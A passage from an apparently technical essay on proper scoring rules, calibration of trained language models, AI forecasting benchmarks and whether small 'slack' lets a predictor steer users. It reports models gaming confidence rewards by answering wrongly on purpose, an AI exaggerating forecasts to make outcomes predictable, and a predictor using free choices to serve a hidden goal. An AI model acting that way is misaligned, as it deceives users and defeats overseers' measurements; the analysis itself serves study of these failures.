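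An idealised optimiser could adjust the report directly, using the exact expected loss. If each step moved the report by a tenth of the slope, it would remove a fifth of the remaining error, and an error of 0.10 would fall below 0.001 after 21 steps. The original error adds 0.01 to the expected loss, so a person who ignored losses of that size would have no reason to correct it.

The Pittsburgh error rates are therefore weak evidence of how accurate a trained model will be. Boredom and misread payoff tables do not affect an optimiser, and minimising average loss does not reward hedging against a bad outcome. But a language model whose instructions only describe a scoring rule is not corrected by training on that rule, because its parameters stay fixed.

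Expected loss is also flat near the truthful forecast when a model is trained, because the flatness comes from the scoring rule. Real training uses outcomes rather than exact expected losses, and on a single question luck far outweighs the average penalty for a small error. An optimiser therefore needs many examples to detect small errors that a person would overlook.

An optimiser is also sensitive to side incentives. Given enough data, an optimiser trained on the score and the benefit together would move the forecast by the full percentage point, whereas a busy person might ignore the consultant's tiny net gain.

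## Experiments with trained models

A real optimiser adjusts a network's parameters, which tie the reports on different questions together, so it cannot adjust each report separately as the idealised optimiser of the last section can. It also has a limited number of outcomes to learn from. Trained models therefore still have some excess loss. Experimenters can measure this loss directly only if they know the true probabilities, and in few experiments do they know them.

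### Where the excess loss comes from

Part of the excess loss can come from the model's form. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using logistic regression, in which the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), must be a straight-line function of the input. The input x runs from −3 to 3. The event never happens when x is below −1, always happens when x is above 1, and happens half the time in between. A logistic curve rises smoothly, so it cannot follow these steps. The curve with the lowest expected logarithmic loss gives a probability of about 0.79 at x = 0.9, where the true probability is 0.50. Its average excess loss is about 0.08 nats, and more data would not reduce it.

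The best logistic curve under the quadratic loss gives about 0.74 at the same point. When a model cannot represent the true probabilities, the choice of scoring rule affects which forecasts training converges to, as well as how quickly it converges.

Finite data causes a different problem. Liu, Kaku and colleagues (2021) studied it in *Deep Probability Estimation*, using photographs of faces. For each photograph, they chose a probability that the person had an imaginary disease, based on the person's age, and drew an outcome from that probability. They trained networks on the photographs and outcomes with the logarithmic loss. When they drew new outcomes on every pass through the data, the networks became well calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 0.4 happened about 40 per cent of the time. When they kept the first set of outcomes, the networks eventually memorised them and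 reported only probabilities of 0 or 1.

Memorising training outcomes increases the expected loss on new ones. If the true probability is 0.7, a network that repeats the outcome in its training data has a training loss of zero, but its expected quadratic loss on a new outcome for the same photograph is 0.42, twice the unavoidable 0.21. Liu and colleagues found that the reports were still fairly well calibrated if they stopped training when the loss on held-out data was lowest. They also proved that a logistic model with enough inputs per training example follows the same pattern, improving at first but eventually reporting only 0 and 1.

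Stopping training early also adds excess loss, because it leaves the optimisation unfinished. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists several reasons a model trained with a proper reward can be miscalibrated, including limited capacity, finite data, imperfect optimisation and a change in the kind of question asked after training. It says that such a reward gives the correct incentive for calibration but does not guarantee it.

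### What the average loss can tell an evaluator

A model's average loss is its average excess loss plus the average unavoidable loss, but an evaluator usually knows only the total. In an example from Liu and colleagues, half the events in a dataset have a probability of 0.25 and the other half 0.75. A model that reports 0.50 every time has an average quadratic loss of 0.25, of which 0.1875 is unavoidable and 0.0625 is excess. A model that reports 0.50 for tosses of a fair coin also has an average loss of 0.25, but no excess. If the loss curve levels off at 0.25, the evaluator cannot tell from the curve whether the excess is 0.0625 or zero.

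Comparing two models on the same questions partly solves this problem, because the unavoidable loss is the same for both and drops out of the difference between their losses. If one model's expected loss is 0.02 lower than the other's, the worse model has an excess loss of at least 0.02, but the better model's excess loss is still unknown.

A known average excess loss limits how many reports can be far off. Under the quadratic rule, every report that is off by t or more adds at least t² to the total. If the average excess loss is e, then

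fraction of questions with a deviation of t or more ≤ e / t².

If the average excess loss is 0.0001, at most 1 per cent of reports can be off by 0.1 or more. The earlier example reaches this limit, with 100 such reports out of 10,000. For the logarithmic rule, Pinsker's inequality halves the limit to e / (2t²), where e is the average excess loss in nats and t is the error threshold.

This limit applies only to the mix of questions used to calculate the average. If the model's users mostly ask about the worst 1 per cent of cases, their average excess loss could be 0.01, a hundred times the measured figure.

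### How strongly each rule pulls on a network

Networks usually produce a log-odds value and convert it to a probability. To find how the loss changes with the log-odds, we multiply its slope in q, which is w(q)(q − p), by q(1 − q), the rate at which the probability changes with the log-odds. The slopes are:

- logarithmic: q − p
- quadratic: 2(q − p)q(1 − q)
- spherical: (q − p)q(1 − q) / (q² + (1 − q)²)^(3/2)

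Leaving aside reports of exactly 0 and 1, all three slopes are zero only at q = p and agree in sign everywhere else. They differ in size, and the next table gives their sizes as multiples of the logarithmic slope.

| Report q | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |

At a report of 0.01, the slope of the expected score with respect to the log-odds is about 2 per cent as large under the quadratic rule as under the logarithmic rule. Suppose a network reports 0.01 for an event whose true probability is 0.50, and each training step changes the log-odds by this slope. The report passes 0.40 after 12 steps under the logarithmic rule and after about 120 under the quadratic rule. On Bickel's scale, the quadratic rule still needs more than three times as many steps.

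A network that is confidently wrong recovers slowly under the quadratic and spherical rules. If training stops too soon, models trained with different rules can end up with different reports, even though the rules have the same optimum.

### Language models trained with three rules

*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* compared the logarithmic, quadratic and spherical rules by training networks to translate and summarise text. A language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The experiments replaced the usual logarithmic loss on these probabilities with the quadratic or spherical loss and kept the other settings the same.

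Models trained from scratch on English–German translation, English–French translation and news summaries learned fastest and gave the best results with the logarithmic rule, followed by the spherical rule and then the quadratic rule. The paper suggests that the logarithmic rule's larger slope early in training may be one reason. This is plausible given the translation models' vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. When each token has a probability near 1/32,000, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit has a magnitude of about 1 for the logarithmic rule, 1/180 for the spherical rule and 1/16,000 for the quadratic rule, which matches the order in which the models learned.

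But the paper acknowledges that the settings came from earlier work with the logarithmic loss, and better settings for the other rules might have narrowed the difference.

The order changed when training began with the logarithmic rule and switched to another rule for the last part. On English–German translation, BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation, was 27.61 with the logarithmic rule throughout, 28.01 after a switch to the quadratic rule and 28.07 after a switch to the spherical rule. LLaMA-7B, a larger language model that the experimenters tuned to follow instructions, averaged 17.6 over four translation tasks with the logarithmic rule, 20.9 with the quadratic and 21.0 with the spherical.

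These results don't show which rule brings the probabilities closest to the truth. BLEU scores only the translation that a search procedure picks, so a model's BLEU score can improve without its probabilities for the other possible translations becoming more accurate. When the experimenters switched to the quadratic or spherical rule, the model's logarithmic score became much worse while its BLEU score improved.

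A side experiment in the same paper, on label smoothing, bears more directly on slack. Label smoothing, which engineers sometimes use, trains a model towards probabilities slightly less extreme than the data. In the paper's example, with 100 possible labels, the smoothed target gives 0.901 to the correct label and 0.001 to each of the others. A model that reports certainty instead of the smoothed target has an excess loss of 0.0099 under the quadratic rule, about 0.00005 under the spherical rule, and infinity under the logarithmic rule.

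The researchers reported that, in practice, smoothing could have almost no effect on training under the quadratic and spherical rules, which they attributed to the flatness of the loss near its minimum. Across ten translation tasks, adding smoothing to the spherical loss raised the average BLEU score only from 33.86 to 33.89. When they added a logarithmic penalty for labels given less than their smoothed probability, the average rose to 34.43. This fits the flatness explanation, though BLEU is again an indirect measure.

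### Training on known probabilities

Most later work on training language models with scoring rules uses reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to produce outputs that earned high numerical rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested this method on a task with known probabilities. They created 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories, gave each category a random probability of a "yes", and drew the answers from those probabilities. They then trained a very small model to report a probability for each category, in whole percentage points from 1 to 99, with the logarithmic score as its reward.

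Bereket and Leskovec compared several training algorithms. One was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is popular for language models. GRPO samples several reports on the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They also tested RLOO, PPO, and GRPO without the division. They repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B, a language model that predicted whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell.

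The table gives the expected calibration error, computed by sorting reports into bins and averaging the gap between the mean report and the frequency of the event in each bin.

| Algorithm | Invented questions | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

On the invented questions, the model trained with standard GRPO reported 0.99 for every category with a true probability above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. The reward was strictly proper, but dividing by the standard deviation changed what the algorithm maximised.

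Bereket and Leskovec explain that once the reports cluster above one half, the rewards vary more when the event does not happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. A short calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose the sampled reports lie within a narrow spread s around q. If the event happens, the reward rises with the report at a rate of 1/q, so the rewards have a spread of about s/q, and dividing by it leaves a rate of 1/s. If the event does not happen, the reward falls at a rate of 1/(1 − q), and the division leaves a fall of 1/s. The expected push on the report is therefore

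(p − (1 − p)) / s = (2p − 1) / s.

It no longer depends on q, and its sign depends only on whether p is above one half. Absolute error, which is not a proper rule, has the same property, and its best report is also 0 or 1. Switching to the quadratic or spherical rule would not help, because the division removes the slope of any smooth rule.

The low figures for the other algorithms probably measure how well the reports match the simulated answers rather than the probabilities that generated them. Each category had about 500 answers, so its observed frequency would typically differ from the generating probability by one or two percentage points, which is more than a calibration error of 0.002. Even a model that reproduced every observed frequency exactly would have a mean squared distance of about 0.0003 from the generating probabilities.

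### Rewards for stated confidence

Other researchers have trained language models to answer a question and then state the probability that the answer is right. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) rewards the stated probability with the logarithmic score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the quadratic score and add one point for a correct answer. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a quadratic loss from a reward for correctness.

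The reward includes a point for correctness because the model now influences the event it is forecasting. A model rewarded only for its confidence score can give a deliberately wrong answer, report a confidence of 0 and receive a perfect score. With the extra point, a model that truthfully reports its probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so an answer that is more likely to be right has a higher expected reward.

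Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining facts from different paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs. The model trained with their reward had a calibration error of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1 per cent, compared with 0.37 and 63.0 per cent for a model rewarded only for correctness. It was less well calibrated on six other datasets, where its calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model rewarded only for correctness.

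One part of the study varied only the scoring rule. The researchers trained two separate networks, one with the logarithmic loss and one with the quadratic loss, to judge answers from the model trained on correctness alone. On HotpotQA, both networks had an average quadratic loss of 0.22, and the calibration error was 0.07 for the logarithmic network and 0.09 for the quadratic one. On the other datasets, the logarithmic network did better, with a calibration error of 0.24 compared with 0.33. When the networks were trained on mathematics problems, the two rules tied on mathematics, and the quadratic network did better elsewhere, with a calibration error of 0.27 compared with 0.33. Neither rule was consistently better, and differences this small between single training runs could easily be due to chance.

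The same comparison puts a lower limit on one model's excess loss. The model trained only on correctness had an average quadratic loss of 0.37 when it rated its own answers, which is what a model gets if it always reports certainty and is right 63 per cent of the time. The separate networks had a loss of 0.22 on the same answers. The model's excess loss was therefore at least about 0.15, equivalent to its stated probability being off by 0.39 on every question. Nobody knows how much of the remaining 0.22 was unavoidable.

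Contradictory reports can also reveal an error when the true probabilities are unknown. If a model gives one answer a confidence of 0.7 and an incompatible answer 0.6, at least one report must be off by 0.15 or more. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. The sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets, even with the quadratic reward.

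### Changing the rule and keeping the rest

The most systematic comparison of rewards is by Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They trained three small language models on HotpotQA and two mathematics datasets, using algorithms without GRPO's division. The next table gives the accuracy by difficulty of Qwen 2.5 (3B) on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

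| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus quadratic score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus twice the quadratic score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Quadratic score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without the point for correctness, the model learned to answer wrongly, sometimes writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Even with that point, doubling the quadratic score gives a deliberately wrong answer a higher expected reward than the model's best answer whenever the best answer has less than an even chance of being right. With an undoubled logarithmic score in nats, the threshold is about 65 per cent. Accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions, where such answers are most common.

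In the earlier bank-run example, the newspaper's AI made the outcome easier to predict by exaggerating its forecast. Here a trained model did something similar by giving up on the answer. Its reported confidence could still be perfectly accurate, so measuring slack would not reveal the problem.

Tan and colleagues then compared rewards under which honest effort is the best policy. Each combines correctness with a proper rule, but they penalise overconfidence and underconfidence differently because their curvature differs. Tan and colleagues call two of the rewards "Overconfidence-1000" and the "Brier-log hybrid". "Brier-1" is the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

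| Reward | Curvature at 0.2 | At 0.5 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Brier-1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 1.25 | 2 | 5 |

When curvature falls as the report rises, reporting above the truth lowers the expected score less than reporting below it by the same amount. The model trained with the Overconfidence-1000 reward was indeed overconfident on a set of mathematics problems, almost as much as a model trained on correctness alone. Training with the other two rewards produced good calibration. The same tendency appeared across models and datasets, with one exception that the researchers attribute to badly formatted answers.

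The truthful report is the unique best one under all three rewards, so a perfect optimiser would have produced the same confidence each time. The differences in confidence are the clearest evidence so far that the shape of a proper rule near the truth affects the confidence a trained language model ends up reporting. The cause may be the direction of the penalty's asymmetry, but it may also be that Overconfidence-1000 has a much weaker incentive overall at high confidence. At 0.8 its curvature is about a tenth of Brier-1's, which makes the slack about three times as wide. Language models trained for correctness tend to start out overconfident, so a weak incentive could have left more of that overconfidence in place. A reward with the same low curvature at every report would help to separate the two explanations.

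On one of the mathematics datasets, training with the hybrid reward reduced accuracy on easy problems from 53 to 33 per cent, even though in theory a wrong answer is never advantageous under that reward. Tan and colleagues note that their results depend on how stable the training is.

Their measure of over- and underconfidence is also coarse. It is the difference between accuracy and average confidence, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Models trained on real forecasting questions, such as those in *AlphaBet*, are even harder to check, because each event happens only once and there is no frequency to compare the forecast with.

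### What a nearly minimal loss implies

Błasiok and colleagues showed that a model is close to calibrated if no gentle adjustment to its reports would reduce its loss by much, even if that loss is far above the lowest possible. The adjustments they consider depend only on the report, such as lowering every 0.8 to 0.75. An adjustment is gentle if two reports that differ by 0.01 are adjusted by amounts that differ by at most 0.01.

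They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error, the largest possible average of (y − q)η(q). Here η is any function of the report that stays between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than the report does. For the quadratic loss they prove that

(calibration error)² ≤ largest reduction in loss ≤ 2 × calibration error.

The first inequality has a short proof. Let the calibration error be β, and let η be the function that attains it. Adding βη(q) to every report changes the average quadratic loss by −2β² plus β² times the average of η², which is at most 1. The loss therefore falls by at least β². (Cutting off adjusted reports at 0 and 1 can only reduce it further.)

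For squared loss, the calibration error is at most the square root of the largest reduction in loss that a gentle adjustment can achieve. If that reduction is at most 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01. A model that always reports 0.72 for events with a probability of 0.70 meets the bound exactly, with a calibration error of 0.02 and a possible reduction of 0.0004. For logarithmic loss, where the adjustments apply to the log-odds, the calibration error is at most the square root of half the possible reduction, which is the same form as Pinsker's inequality.

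This result suggests why large neural networks are often well calibrated while logistic regression sometimes is not. A few extra layers can make a gentle adjustment to a network's predictions, so a well-trained network should already have made any such adjustment that would noticeably reduce its loss. Logistic regression cannot adjust its predictions in this way. Błasiok and colleagues present the argument about networks as a heuristic, not a proof. The argument also concerns loss on new data, so a network that has memorised its training outcomes may still be poorly calibrated.

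The heuristic fails for standard GRPO. If the categories' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those above one half average 0.75, and the model reports 0.99 for all of them. Lowering 0.99 to 0.75 and raising 0.01 to 0.25 would be gentle enough to qualify and would cut the average quadratic loss by 0.058. The training algorithm did not make this change because its updates no longer followed the loss.

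That adjustment would make the model calibrated but not accurate. It would still report 0.75 for every category with a true probability between 0.50 and 1, with an average excess loss of 0.021. An adjustment based only on the report cannot remove this error, because all those categories get the same report. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, the model that always reports 0.50 is perfectly calibrated but off by 0.25 on every question. The theorem gives a guarantee about the average outcome among questions with similar reports, and a much weaker one about any single question.

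To measure the error on a single question, an evaluator needs that question's true probability. When an AI agent carries out a task on a computer, the evaluator can get this probability from repeated runs. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) defines the true probability of success at any point in a task as the fraction of runs that would succeed if the evaluator restarted the agent from that point many times. The evaluator can then compare the agent's stated chance of success with that fraction.

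Raghu and colleagues show that counting unfinished runs as failures, though convenient, changes the best report to the probability of succeeding within the time limit. If 60 per cent of runs would eventually succeed but a quarter of those run out of time, the best report falls from 0.60 to 0.45, a far larger shift than the slack around either number.

Estimating the true probability by repetition also requires many runs. When the probability is near one half, getting a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 runs from the same starting point.

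## What forecasting records can detect

An election happens only once, so an evaluator looking for small deviations in forecasts of real events has to pool many different questions. Testing an AI agent is different because the evaluator can restart it thousands of times from the same point.

### How many questions a small deviation takes

Suppose a forecaster reports 0.52 on a long series of independent yes/no questions whose true probabilities are all 0.50. The evaluator counts a deviation as real if it is at least two standard errors from zero. (The standard error is the typical effect of luck on an average.)

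An evaluator can look for the deviation by taking the quadratic loss of the actual report, 0.52, on each question and subtracting the loss that an undistorted report of 0.50 would have had. The difference is −0.0196 if the event happens and 0.0204 if it does not, so it has a mean of 0.0004 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Over N questions the standard error is 0.02/√N, which puts the mean two standard errors above zero when N is 10,000. The logarithmic and spherical rules need nearly the same number of questions, because their noise changes in proportion to their penalties.

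Comparing the average outcome with the report takes far fewer questions. If the report is 52 per cent and the event happens 50 per cent of the time, the gap is 0.02. A single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the gap reaches two standard errors at 2,500 questions.

The factor of four comes from where each method draws its line. The difference between the two losses is

(q − y)² − (p − y)² = 2(q − p)(m − y),

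where m is the midpoint between the report and the true probability, here 0.51. The undistorted report therefore wins the score comparison whenever the average outcome is below 0.51. To be confident of that win, the evaluator has to distinguish 0.50 from 0.51, which is half the gap between 0.50 and 0.52, and halving a gap quadruples the number of questions.

Detecting a deviation d at probability p takes about 4p(1 − p)/d² questions using the average outcome and 16p(1 − p)/d² using the score comparison. For a deviation of 0.02 at p = 0.9, that is 900 and 3,600 questions. With this many questions, either method still misses the deviation about half the time, because the expected result lies on the detection threshold. Detecting it four times in five takes about twice as many questions.

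Forecasts about the same economy tend to go wrong together, so each extra question adds less information. If questions come in groups of m whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, both numbers grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For groups of eight with a correlation of 0.5, they become 11,250 and 45,000. A correlation across the whole set is worse. Even at 0.01, it keeps the standard error of the average outcome from falling below 0.05, so no number of questions is enough to detect a deviation of 0.02.

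Deviations in opposite directions cancel when the evaluator averages over questions. If three quarters of the reports are 0.02 too high and the rest are 0.02 too low, the net shift is 0.01, and the evaluator needs 10,000 questions instead of 2,500. If the two kinds are equally common, no number of questions is enough. Comparing scores avoids this problem only if the evaluator has the undistorted report for every question, which nobody has for real events. In the three-quarters example, an evaluator who can only subtract the same correction from every report would need 40,000 questions for a score comparison.

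### What current benchmarks could expose

ForecastBench is a continuously updated test for AI forecasters. Every question is still open when a model answers it, so the model cannot have seen the result (*ForecastBench*, 2024). Market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, while dataset questions are generated from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The benchmark compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

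Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counted the resolved questions as of 11 August 2026. The superforecasters had 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions, and some AI entries had up to 3,076 market questions.

Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems ("bots") compete with one another and with a team of ten professional forecasters. According to its report on the spring 2026 tournament, the bots answered 297 scored questions. The professionals answered 99 of those, including 63 yes/no questions.

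The table gives the smallest steady deviation that would reach two standard errors if the questions were independent and each had a true probability of one half.

| Record | Questions | From average outcomes | From scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, superforecasters, market | 57 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Metaculus, yes/no questions shared with professionals | 63 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| ForecastBench, superforecasters, dataset | 521 | 0.044 | 0.088 |
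| ForecastBench, largest AI market record | 3,076 | 0.018 | 0.036 |

These figures for the smallest detectable shift are somewhat too high for market questions. Dominus found that half of those questions had a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, and at a probability of 0.95 the smallest detectable shift is less than half as large. The figures are too low for dataset questions, because one question can have up to eight forecasts with different end dates. If the 521 forecasts came in groups of eight, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the smallest detectable shift would be about 0.09 instead of 0.044.

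### The gap between AI systems and experts

Comparisons between forecasters attract the most attention, but they are noisier than a comparison with an undistorted report. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 per cent of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

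The humans and the systems mostly answered different questions, so the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the quadratic loss of the market price from the forecaster's own. By Dominus's calculation, the superforecasters' loss was 0.0173 below the market's (95 per cent interval 0.0016 to 0.0354) and Cassi AI's was 0.0220 below (0.0055 to 0.0403). If the two errors are independent, the gap of 0.0047 between them has a standard error of about 0.012, so a real difference would have to be about 0.025 to be detectable. A forecaster who was off by 0.16 on every question would have an excess loss that large.

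The interval for the superforecasters also implies that the difference between their loss and the market's has a standard deviation of about 0.065 per question, versus 0.02 in the ideal comparison. With the larger figure, detecting an average excess loss of 0.0004 would take about 100,000 market questions.

Dominus compared 527 forecasters with the market price in this way, and 442 did significantly worse. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better.

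The human forecasts date from July 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with this fixed baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Institute lists the same weakness among its caveats and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

The benchmark's headline number, the Brier Index, is 100 × (1 − √average quadratic loss). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* at first described it as strictly proper, then corrected the claim in March 2026. On a single question, the index reduces to absolute error, which is not a proper rule. Over many questions, the incentive to misreport almost disappears. For 500 independent questions with a true probability of 0.7, the report that maximizes the expected index is about 0.0004 too high.

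In the Metaculus tournament, the team of the ten best bots scored 1.25 points below the professionals on the 99 questions they shared, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had been 20.03 points behind. Metaculus bases these points on the logarithmic rule, and one point on a yes/no question equals 0.01 nats. The interval therefore extends 3.6 points, or 0.036 nats, either way. A forecaster loses that much on average, compared with reporting truthfully, by giving a probability about 0.13 too high or too low when the true probability is 0.5.

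Nine of the ten professionals still individually outscored every bot. By September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that AI systems had come first, second and fifth in the seasonal Metaculus Cup. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. That may well be right, but at the precision of these scores, two forecasters can score equally while their reports differ by ten percentage points on a typical question.

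### Asking the same question again

An evaluator can also look for deviations without waiting for outcomes, by asking a model the same question several times. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) ran one prompt three times for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96 per cent of the variance in the forecasts came from differences between responses, and the other 4 per cent from differences between runs. Measured by standard deviation, which is the square root of variance, the spread between runs was about a fifth of the total spread.

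Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found much more variation in a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 with web search. They wrote logically related versions of 1,587 ForecastBench questions. One version was the negation, whose probability and the original's must sum to 1. Others divided the possible outcomes into three or more cases, whose probabilities must also sum to 1. The errors in the table are the average squared differences between these sums and 1.

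| Measure | One run | Average of ten runs | Implied limit for unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic loss | 0.1517 | 0.1417 | 0.141 |
| Negation error | 0.0468 | 0.0112 | 0.007 |
| Error across several cases | 0.2237 | 0.1763 | 0.171 |

The last column follows from the other two if the runs are independent. Averaging ten runs divides the variance between runs by ten but leaves any lasting error unchanged, so two measurements are enough to separate them. For negation, the variance between runs accounts for about 85 per cent of the squared error. The rest is a lasting effect of the wording. That effect alone would typically put the sum of the two forecasts about 0.085 away from 1. When the model has to divide probability among several cases, lasting error makes up most of the squared error, and the typical miss from it alone would be about 0.41.

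The same reasoning applies to the quadratic loss. Averaging reduced it by 0.010, so run-to-run variation adds about 0.011 to the loss of a single run. This means one forecast typically differs from the model's own average by 0.105. Web search may contribute to this variation, since each run can find different articles.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested forecasts against ten logical relations. They measured inconsistency as the largest profit a trader could guarantee, whatever happens, by betting against a set of contradictory forecasts under the logarithmic rule. The trader's corrected forecasts score better than the originals by at least that profit under every possible outcome, so the originals have at least that much excess loss whatever the true probabilities are.

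Paleka and colleagues count a failure when a trader could make a guaranteed profit of at least 0.01 nats from the forecasts, roughly the profit available from forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed on 58 per cent of negations and 56 per cent of paraphrases of questions from forecasting sites. The average guaranteed profit on a negation pair was 0.07 nats. Split evenly between the two questions, this is equivalent to each forecast being off by about 0.13 when the true probability is one half. The model answered each question separately, so these figures include both run-to-run variation and effects of the wording.

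Rewording a prompt can change individual forecasts without changing the average score. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared many prompts and, after correcting for multiple tests, found that only one significantly affected accuracy, making it worse. Since small deviations from the truthful forecast hardly affect the score, this is weak evidence that the individual forecasts did not change.

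### Spread without a direction

Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent passes the negation and paraphrase checks. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to reconcile its related forecasts, the contradictions disappeared but the quadratic loss rose by 4 per cent.

Suppose a model's forecasts vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, around an average that is off by b. The expected excess loss under the quadratic rule is

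b² + σ².

Rerunning the question measures the spread of the forecasts, σ, but not their steady bias, b. The GPT-5.1 forecaster's σ² is 0.011, and a steady bias of 0.02 would add only 0.0004 to its excess loss. A model that gave identical answers on every run could have the same excess loss of 0.011 if it were off by 0.105 each time.

Logical checks reveal some steady biases. If a model is biased towards "yes", its probabilities for an event and its negation add up to more than 1. But a model biased towards one candidate can report 0.55 for a win and 0.45 for a defeat when the truth is 0.50 for each, and the check misses this because the forecasts still add up to 1. The published errors are also squared, so they don't show whether the totals were too high or too low. The spread between answers is therefore only a partial measure of slack. It shows that a model's forecasts vary with some loss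 in expected score, but not how far they could all shift in the same direction for the same loss.

To find a lean, an evaluator needs outcomes and a guess about its direction, such as "too optimistic about this company". Testing for a shift of 0.02 takes a separate set of 2,500 questions for each guess. An evaluator who tried 100 unrelated guesses would expect four or five to pass the two-standard-error test by luck.

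### Noise, ignorance or purpose

Suppose the evaluator has enough questions to find that a model reports a probability of 0.52 that a company will succeed, when it succeeds half the time. Training may have stopped before the loss reached its minimum, leaving a random error in the model's parameters. The model may have relied on optimistic press releases because it had no better evidence. Or its training may have rewarded optimism about the company, in which case the deviation serves a purpose.

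All three explanations fit the same reports, outcomes and scores. Averaging over reruns removes noise that varies between runs, but not the effects of ignorance, purpose or an error fixed in the parameters. A larger record makes the estimate of 0.02 more precise but does not help distinguish between the explanations.

Separating these explanations requires an intervention, such as changing who stands to gain from the forecast while keeping the evidence about the event the same. If the reported forecast then changes, random error is unlikely. Ignorance is still possible, because the model may mistake who benefits for evidence about the outcome.

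## Whether slack lets an AI predictor steer its users

A record of outcomes cannot show whether a model's bias serves a purpose. Some researchers want to train models in a way that rules out such a purpose. They propose a system called Scientist AI, which would answer questions with probabilities and pursue no goals. The case for its safety depends partly on how much freedom it has in its answers.

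### One valid answer per question

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls it critical that Scientist AI have only one valid probability for each query. If several answers were equally correct, the system could choose among them to serve a hidden goal without increasing its training loss, and so influence whoever acts on the answer.

The paper's worked concern is a question whose premise has probability zero. A conditional probability is a ratio, so the chance of rain given that an ordinary die shows seven is

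P(rain and seven) / P(seven) = 0 / 0.

This ratio has no definite value, so every answer from 0 to 1 fits the laws of probability equally well, and no amount of training would favour one over another. The paper proposes keeping questions consistent and rejecting any with an impossible premise.

Even a perfectly trained predictor would have this freedom. Slack is a different problem, because making the best answer unique does not narrow the slack around it.

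An unlikely premise creates both problems at once. If a fraction f of training queries use a premise, an error of d in the answers to those queries adds f × d² to the average quadratic loss. If training stops with an average excess loss of 0.0001, an answer whose premise comes up less than once in 10,000 queries could be anything. The error is sure to stay within 0.1 only if the premise comes up at least once in 100 queries. The paper also recommends rejecting questions whose premise has a very small probability, but it gives no cutoff. A cutoff of 1 per cent would exclude many ordinary questions, though developers could use a lower one if they asked about unlikely premises during training more often than those premises occur.

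### How many decisions a small shift can change

Suppose a predictor answers 10,000 yes/no questions whose true probabilities (here, the exact posteriors) are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A different user reads each answer and acts if it is above 0.50. Adding 0.02 to every report makes 200 more users act, because their questions have true probabilities between 0.48 and 0.50. It raises the expected quadratic loss by 0.0004 per question.

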